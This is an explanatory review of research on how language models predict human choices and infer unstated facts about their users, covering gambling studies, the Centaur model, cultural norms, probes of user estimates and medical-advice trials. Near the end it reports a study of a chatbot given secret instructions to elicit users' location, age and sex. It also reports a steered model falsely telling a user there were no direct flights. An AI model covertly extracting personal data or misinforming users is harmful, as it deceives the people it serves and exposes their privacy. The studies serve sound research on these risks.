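*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large collection of human choices between gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. The models received the probabilities and payoffs as text and predicted which option a person would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

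The table shows the results with reasoning. The first score is the correlation between a model's predictions and the share of people who chose each option. The second is the correlation between the model's predictions and a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value.

| Model | Learned from | Match with people | Match with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Text | 0.46 | 0.57 |
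| Llama 3 70B | Text | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Text and images | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Uncertain | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | Text and images | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's own choices | – | – | 0.48 |

All five models followed expected value more closely than people do, and the GPT models followed it almost perfectly. But GPT-4o's predictions matched people's choices better than the expected-value rule did (0.61 against 0.48), so GPT-4o must have tended to depart from the rule where people do, though much less often.

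Reasoning also made the predictions too uniform. In a trial, the models' reasoned answers were the same every time, so where people split 60 to 40, the models split 100 to 0. Reasoning increased the average squared error for both Llama models and GPT-4 Turbo, although it also raised their correlation with people's choices. When GPT-4o was asked what percentage of people would choose each option, its match with expected value fell only to 0.85.

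The prompt may have caused part of the effect, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". It also specified that a negative result would pay no bonus. Expected value is therefore an imperfect standard of rationality here, because when gambles include possible losses, the option with the higher expected value does not always pay more on average.

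In a follow-up, GPT-4o's predictions hardly changed when the prompt gave the person's sex and age group. They changed more when the prompt described the chooser as a monkey, with the match with expected value falling from about 0.97 to 0.87 and the match with real human choices rising from about 0.54 to 0.63. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices, but did not do so for people.

### From a choice back to a preference

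In a second task, the models had to infer what someone likes from what they chose. Liu and colleagues took the task from a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. Taking X alone instead of a bag of four other sweets suggests a strong liking for X, but taking a bag when it is the only one on offer gives no evidence of what the chooser likes.

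Psychologists model this inference in two steps. The first gives the probability that a person with known tastes chooses option *j*:

*p*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*U*ₖ)

Here *U*ⱼ is the total utility of the items in option *j*, and the sum covers all the options. The second step uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's tastes from the choice. Suppose every other sweet has a utility of 1, and X has a utility of either 2 (a mild liking) or 5 (a strong one).

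| Choice | Probability if X is worth 2 | Probability if X is worth 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with no alternative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X over one other sweet | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| X over four other sweets | 0.12 | 0.73 | 6.1 |

The ratio is the factor by which the choice should raise the odds of a strong liking. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of rational models of this kind. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, and text-only Llama 3 70B's correlated at 0.92.

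### Why both results can hold

Because the first task measures what people do and the second measures what they conclude about each other, a model can fail the first and pass the second if people themselves overestimate how rational others are. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people predicted that others' choices would be closer to expected value than those choices really were. Someone who would take the certain 30 dollars might therefore expect more people to accept the gamble than actually would.

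On this account, the models match people's expectations of one another. Text is full of these expectations because writers often explain why somebody did something. Liu and colleagues also suggest that editing removes reasoning errors from books and articles, so the people in them seem more logical than real people. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Nobody collected people's predictions for these gambles, so it is not certain that people would have made the same mistake as the models.

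A model that was only good at logic would also agree with people on the second task, because the task's rational answers are mostly the intuitive ones. A version with electric shocks instead of sweets helps to test this explanation, because people's rankings were less rational there. GPT-4o's rankings stayed closer to people's (0.87) than to the best rational model's (0.74), so it had apparently learned something about how people judge others besides the logic.

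Models also overestimate what people know. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a study in which models predicted people's answers to ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. In one case, the model predicted that most participants would get all ten right. A model's training text is much more likely to contain the correct number of bones than people's wrong guesses.

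### Whether newer models choose more like people

The models in the gambling study date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently. Bini and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. Gambles mainly concern preferences, so newer models might choose more like people on them, although a model that chooses like a person may not be good at predicting what people will choose.

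Models also differ in their attitudes to risk. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), a GPT model and Gemini were more cautious than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second OpenAI model took more risks. These models presumably learned from broadly similar text, so fine-tuning probably explains some of the difference.

A model can also make human-like choices while weighing the options differently. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. According to the theory they tested, a buyer values an option at

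*u* = α_Q *q* − α_P *p*

where *q* is its quality, *p* is its price, and the two α values are the weights the buyer gives them. Describing the purchase as a treat should make people give more weight to quality and less to price, compared with describing it as a routine purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often in the treat-like situations, as people do. But in the ten models whose weights the researchers could estimate, both weights shifted in the predicted direction in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and situation. If each weight had moved up or down at random, the figure would have been 25 per cent.

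Four of the ten models showed the predicted pattern on average across all the situations. Three of the four were text-only (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two Qwen3 models), and none was a multimodal Gemma 3 model, so a model does not seem to need pictures to show the pattern. No people took this test, so "human-like" here means consistent with the theory and with earlier experiments on shoppers.

### A model trained on records of real choices

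If ordinary text gives an idealised picture of how people choose, training on their actual choices should correct it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the text-only model that had made poor animations, on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, and called the result Centaur. The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, in about 254 million tokens.

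One example, which closely resembles the 30-dollar gamble, offers a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. It records that the participant took the 3 points, although the gamble's expected value is 3.2. Fine-tuning penalised only errors in predicting the tokens that recorded a choice, so the model learned to predict what participants did and not how experimenters word their instructions. The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

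Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest, as well as on experiments that were not in the dataset. The table gives the average penalty, −ln *p*, for the participants' actual choices, with the corresponding typical probability in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
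| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | – |

Centaur did better than Llama in every test, and it beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. In the slot-machine test, which had three options, the specialised model did only slightly better than guessing because the researchers had fitted it to an experiment with two. Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning tasks, so Centaur's gain over Llama on that test suggests that it had learned something about how people answer in experiments in general.

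These scores are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, even though choices13k is part of Psych-101, because Centaur receives a participant's earlier choices in the session, while the models Liu and colleagues tested had to predict from a single gamble. But Llama received the same history as Centaur, so the difference between those two must come from fine-tuning.

The kind of text used for fine-tuning mattered. Binz and colleagues also tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, role-play or reasoning, and none predicted people better than the original. Centaur improved on Llama without any pictures, so lack of sight was not what had limited Llama on these tasks. This conclusion may not extend to experiments that can't be expressed in text, which Binz and colleagues acknowledge Psych-101 leaves out. Sight would matter most in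 those experiments.

Training data can help a model predict people's choices without describing people. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) notes that the internal activations of an early Llama model predicted risky choices poorly unless the model was fine-tuned on such choices. The researchers trained another language model on artificial arithmetic problems. Its activations accounted for human choices best when the probabilities and amounts in the problems appeared as often as they do in real life. What looks like knowledge of human caution may therefore come partly from learning which numbers people usually deal with.

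### Prediction and explanation

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and critics have mostly objected to this claim rather than to the scores. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, so it could at most lead to a unified model of behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that reproducing people's choices does not show that a model works as the mind does. The jam experiment supports this second objection, because the models made the expected choices without the expected change in how they weighed price and quality.

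The original article partly answers the critics by arguing that an opaque model can help researchers find a mechanism. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple written rule did not. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers revised the rule to combine the number of good ratings with the experts' reliability, it fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. However, the mechanism came from the revised rule, so the critics' point still applies to Centaur itself.

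### Whose behaviour the text records

Psych-101 has a strong bias towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, whom psychologists call WEIRD. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) describes the same bias in the internet text used to pretrain models.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) shows how this might affect a model's picture of other societies. It uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in each of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all multimodal, were asked to estimate each society's average rating.

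The study measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. If three societies rate a behaviour −1, 0 and 1, a model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has the pattern right but makes the differences only 40 per cent of their real size. In the study, the models' estimated differences were 43 to 49 per cent of their real size, and the average correlation with the real pattern was only 0.23 to 0.33. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between them, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

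When the prompt named no country, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its US estimates. These ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. The models therefore defaulted to their own idea of Americans, much as they portrayed gamblers as more rational than they are. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found a different Western default on questions about values, where answers given as a "typical person" fell among those of Catholic European countries.

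The models also made smaller errors for more developed societies, but this is weaker evidence of a Western bias than it seems. Those societies tended to have more typical norms, and most of the link between development and error disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues controlled for this and for how widely each society's ratings varied.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over what is vulgar, but they treat this as provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours. Their explanation is consistent with reporting bias, since a traveller is more likely to mention that couples don't kiss in public than that people talk on buses. The survey is an imperfect standard because, on average, 70 per cent of each society's participants were students.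 But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its match with their answers.

### Differences within a group

A model can get a group's average right and still misrepresent its members. If half of a group answers 2 on a five-point scale and half answers 4, a model that always answers 3 has the correct average but matches no one's answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a study that compared the answers of 3,200 people across 16 identities with those of models told to answer as members of the same groups. According to *StereoTales* (2026), that study found that models understated the differences within groups even when they matched the average. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) also reports that models answering opinion surveys overestimated how many members of each group held its most common view.

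Next-word prediction doesn't by itself require this uniformity. The penalty −ln *p* is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so a model trained on a 60–40 split should predict 60–40. But most text doesn't record how many people in a group hold each view, and later fine-tuning can push answers away from the human distribution, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* points out. These studies don't separate the two causes, which need different remedies.

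Models that learn from images also make such errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), Gemini and Qwen models rated videos while playing real participants. The models gave higher ratings when playing younger people, although the participants' own ratings did not differ by age, and they understated a real difference between women's and men's ratings.

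## Judging a user the system cannot see

A survey or a gamble tests what a model encodes about a group, but a chatbot has to answer one person. If that person only types, the model cannot see them and has to infer whatever they don't mention.

### Guessing who wrote a text

People often reveal more about themselves in ordinary writing than they intend. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre.

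The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer eight attributes of each user, with three guesses per attribute. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for its first guesses.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
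| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The text-only Llama 2 scored 51 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 66 per cent with 70 billion, so the ability improved with size without any training on images. Even after a commercial program removed place names, dates, ages and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 got the location right about 55 per cent of the time.

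"Right" here means that the model's answer matched the researchers' answer. The researchers inferred their answers from the comments, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and the Reddit users never confirmed them. They also scored only the attributes they felt fairly sure about, 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (520 × 8), or about a quarter. The 85.5 per cent therefore applies only to attributes that a careful human reader could infer, not to a stranger's whole profile.

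In a newer study, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) started from known profiles, which avoids the first problem but introduces another. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about their mental health. They instructed it to treat personal information as private and to keep sensitive matters vague. They then used a separate model to try to recover 21 attributes from each conversation. It recovered 33 to 41 per cent of a profile, and for the attributes it inferred, its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and longer conversations were not notably more revealing than short ones.

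But a language model simulated the users, with the profile in its prompt. Such a model may express a profile through the same stereotypes that another model uses to guess it, which would make the guessing too easy. Wang and colleagues found a similar amount of disclosure overall in real counselling transcripts, but this doesn't rule out the problem.

Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, asked fifteen Japanese users of ChatGPT's paid version to have GPT-5.2 write a profile of them from their past conversations, then rate each item from 1 (not correct) to 6 (correct). They gave 72 per cent of the inferences by the slower "Thinking" version a 5 or 6. The share was 80 per cent for both interests and the overall description of the person, but 45 per cent for family composition. Family composition is a stricter test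 than the overall description, because people readily accept vague descriptions of their character as accurate. GPT-5.2 can process images, and some users may have sent it pictures in the past.

### What a chatbot encodes about its user

A model can also encode an estimate of its user without being asked for one. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such estimates in a text-only Llama 2 chatbot with 13 billion parameters. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then added "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, to the end of each conversation and recorded the chatbot's internal activity at the last token.

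They then trained a probe for each category, such as "older adult". The probe multiplies each of 5,120 activation values *x*ᵢ by a weight θᵢ and adds up the results to get *z* = Σ θᵢ*x*ᵢ. It turns this total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. On new conversations of the same artificial kind, the best probes were right 94 per cent of the time for gender and 96 to 98 per cent for the other three attributes.

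Nineteen people then used the chatbot with a dashboard that displayed the probes' estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that the estimates existed or were so accurate. But the study provides little evidence that the probes could tell these users apart. All the participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. If none was over 64, a program that always guessed "adult woman with a college education" would have averaged 86 per cent. Over all turns, the estimates were also less accurate for women (58.6 per cent) than for men (70.4 per cent).

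The better evidence comes from changing the estimates. When Chen and colleagues shifted the model's internal activity towards "low socioeconomic status", it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed that there were none. A participant who made the same change while planning ten days in the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary. The activity that the probes identified evidently influenced the answers, whether or not it accurately represented the user.

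Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied where such estimates come from. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, varying whether users stated their identity and whether they mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to a group. They tested three text-only models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 families. When users had not stated a race but mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8 per cent of Gemma conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figure rose from 0 to 24.6 per cent.

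The models rarely revealed these estimates when asked directly. Asked "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of cases. But when a user who had mentioned such interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stating an identity helped, but when users gave their gender and then mentioned interests associated with another, the probe for Llama still assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap" can shift a model's recommendations, and that the size of the shift tracks a change in the model's internal activity.

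Probes like these may not work well on real conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts with explicit clues about the user, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on other prompts of that kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. This casts doubt on the probe results in the earlier study, but not on the evidence from the festival story, which didn't rely on a probe.

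Holmov and colleagues propose a different method. They gave a text-only model a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability *b*ᵢ of each answer. A small added component then compressed the model's internal activity after the conversation into 128 numbers and inserted them into a second copy of the model, which received the question but not the conversation. Training adjusted the component to reduce the difference between the first copy's probabilities and the second copy's, *c*ᵢ:

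*D* = Σ *b*ᵢ ln(*b*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ)

If the first copy gives "male" 0.8 and "female" 0.2, and the second gives each 0.5, *D* is 0.19. It falls to 0 when the two copies agree. The second copy can match the first only if the 128 numbers carry the information about the user.

Probes trained on these numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations. They were scored against the model's own multiple-choice answers, so the results measure how well the probes recover the model's estimate, not whether the estimate is true. The researchers could also change the estimate by editing the numbers. In Llama 3.1, this changed 78 per cent of the answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 13 per cent for random edits of the same size. The targeted edits also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes, so the model does not seem to encode attributes such as gender and education independently.

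### When a good guess is wrong about the person

An estimate can be the best one available and still be wrong about the individual. Suppose a chatbot has 500 women and 500 men as users, and 200 of the women and 50 of the men mention an interest in clothing design. A model that infers "woman" from this interest will be right for 80 per cent of them, and with no other clue it cannot do better. But it will be wrong about all 50 men, so its errors all affect people who are unusual for their group.

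One participant in the dashboard study asked the chatbot what to wear to a party without mentioning his gender, and it kept suggesting dresses.

Models also make guesses that the evidence doesn't support even statistically. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had the text-only Llama 3.3 70B list lasting facts about users from their conversations, and asked three annotators to judge 1,983 of these facts. An additional 22 per cent of the facts drawn from real conversations were doubtful or wrong, compared with those drawn from artificial ones. This difference is another reason to treat results from simulated users with caution.

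The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort the reasons for the annotators' doubts. In 54 per cent of cases, the model had drawn too broad a conclusion, for example that someone "is learning French" because they had asked for one translation. In 16 per cent, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user. When one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately. Like the model, they couldn't check a claim with the user, and could judge only whether the conversation supported it.

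### Medical advice from a written description

In medicine, unusual cases often matter most. Most headaches are harmless, so advice to rest will usually be right, but it could be fatal for someone with bleeding around the brain. Whether a chatbot can tell these cases apart depends on what the person reports and on the chatbot's questions.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written patient scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. All three models received only text, although GPT-4o, unlike the other two, is multimodal.

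| | Relevant condition identified | Right level of care chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. The models' lack of senses is unlikely to explain the difference between the rows, because the written scenario contained everything needed, and the models usually identified a relevant condition when given the full scenario. Most of the information about the condition was lost in the conversation.

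In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion. A doctor would normally ask where it hurts, and the answer might have changed the diagnosis. The models' replies could also depend heavily on wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

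More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models named a relevant condition at some point in around two thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as the participants did in their final answers. The models often listed several possibilities, and the participants had no reliable way to choose among them.

The participants were reading about an imaginary patient. Someone in real pain wouldn't have to look up where it hurts, and might describe it better. But a real patient may also have signs they can't report because they haven't noticed them, such as yellowing skin, slurred speech or confusion, which a nurse in the same room could notice without asking. The study didn't test the effect of missing such signs, so it shows that poor communication alone is enough to cause failure, but not how much a camera would help.

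### What voice and video add

Sight and hearing more obviously help in judging emotion, since "I'm fine" can mean opposite things in different tones of voice. But even people don't always judge better when they can see as well as hear. *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017) reports five experiments with 1,772 participants, who judged other people's emotions more accurately when they only heard them than when they both saw and heard them. Kraus suggests that listeners with nothing to look at pay closer attention to the words and the tone. A computer program may not be distracted in the same way, but the result shows that a voice can convey much of what a listener needs to judge emotion.

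Video can also introduce errors that text avoids. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial programs marketed as able to recognise emotions. One rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled as much. The other rated Black players as more contemptuous than white players when their expressions were ambiguous. These programs are much older than current multimodal models, which may behave differently. But a face reveals a person's apparent race, sex and age as well as their mood, and a model that links those traits to emotions can make a worse judgement with the picture than without it. Text doesn't remove this risk, as the stereotypes about food and hobbies show, but it gives the user more control over which clues the model receives.

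### Asking, checking and referring

When a system lacks a fact about a user, the simplest solution is to ask. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover users' unstated preferences through conversation, although the results varied considerably with the task. But GPT-4o played the users, and real people may leave out more, as the medical study showed.

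Asking users questions also reduces their privacy. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out where its users lived, how old they were and what sex they were. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59 per cent of the time. For sex, they were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. A user asked about their commute cannot tell from the question whether the chatbot will use the answer to plan a journey or to locate them.

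A chatbot can also state how sure it is, or decline to guess. In Seki's study, GPT-5.2 rated its confidence in each inference, and these ratings correlated at 0.41 with the users' ratings of accuracy, which makes stated confidence a useful but rough guide. The model declined to infer the place of origin of 7 of the 15 users and the gender of 6, but it never declined to describe anyone's personality or values. With so few participants, these results are tentative, but they suggest that a model's restraint may depend more on how sensitive a question sounds than on how much evidence there is.

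The dashboard was designed to let users see the model's estimates of them and correct any that were wrong. Participants wanted to see the estimates and liked being able to change them. But six found that seeing them could be uncomfortable, particularly when the estimates were wrong, and one pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". Correction also requires knowing the right answer. When a user had stated their identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues could push the model's internal activity back towards it, and this worked well. When the user hadn't, the researchers pushed the activity towards "no information" instead, and the models' stories and recommendations generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

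A second program can check inferences about a user before a chatbot stores them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on their annotators' judgements and sent the claims it flagged back to the original model for revision. In a trial with 250 claims, the share that people accepted rose from 58 to more than 90 per cent. In a separate test, the classifier caught 93 per cent of the problematic claims, but about 41 per cent of the claims it flagged were sound, so revision may remove or weaken some correct information. That loss may not matter much, because even when models had relevant facts about a user, people judged the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6 per cent of cases.

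Adding a camera or microphone makes most sense when the missing fact is visible or audible and the user cannot describe it, as with a rash or a wheeze. A single photograph may be enough for the rash. Continuous video would also record the user's home and anyone else in it, and the model could use this to infer many more things the user never meant to share. Seven of the 19 participants in the dashboard study were worried about their privacy even though the chatbot had only their typed words.

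The remaining option is to send the person to someone who can examine them, but the model still has to judge, without seeing them, whether they need an examination. In the medical study, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3 per cent of the time, even with the full scenario. A developer could set a fixed rule, such as advising emergency care for any sudden, severe headache. The rule would still depend on the user mentioning that the headache was sudden, and it would send many people with harmless headaches to hospital.
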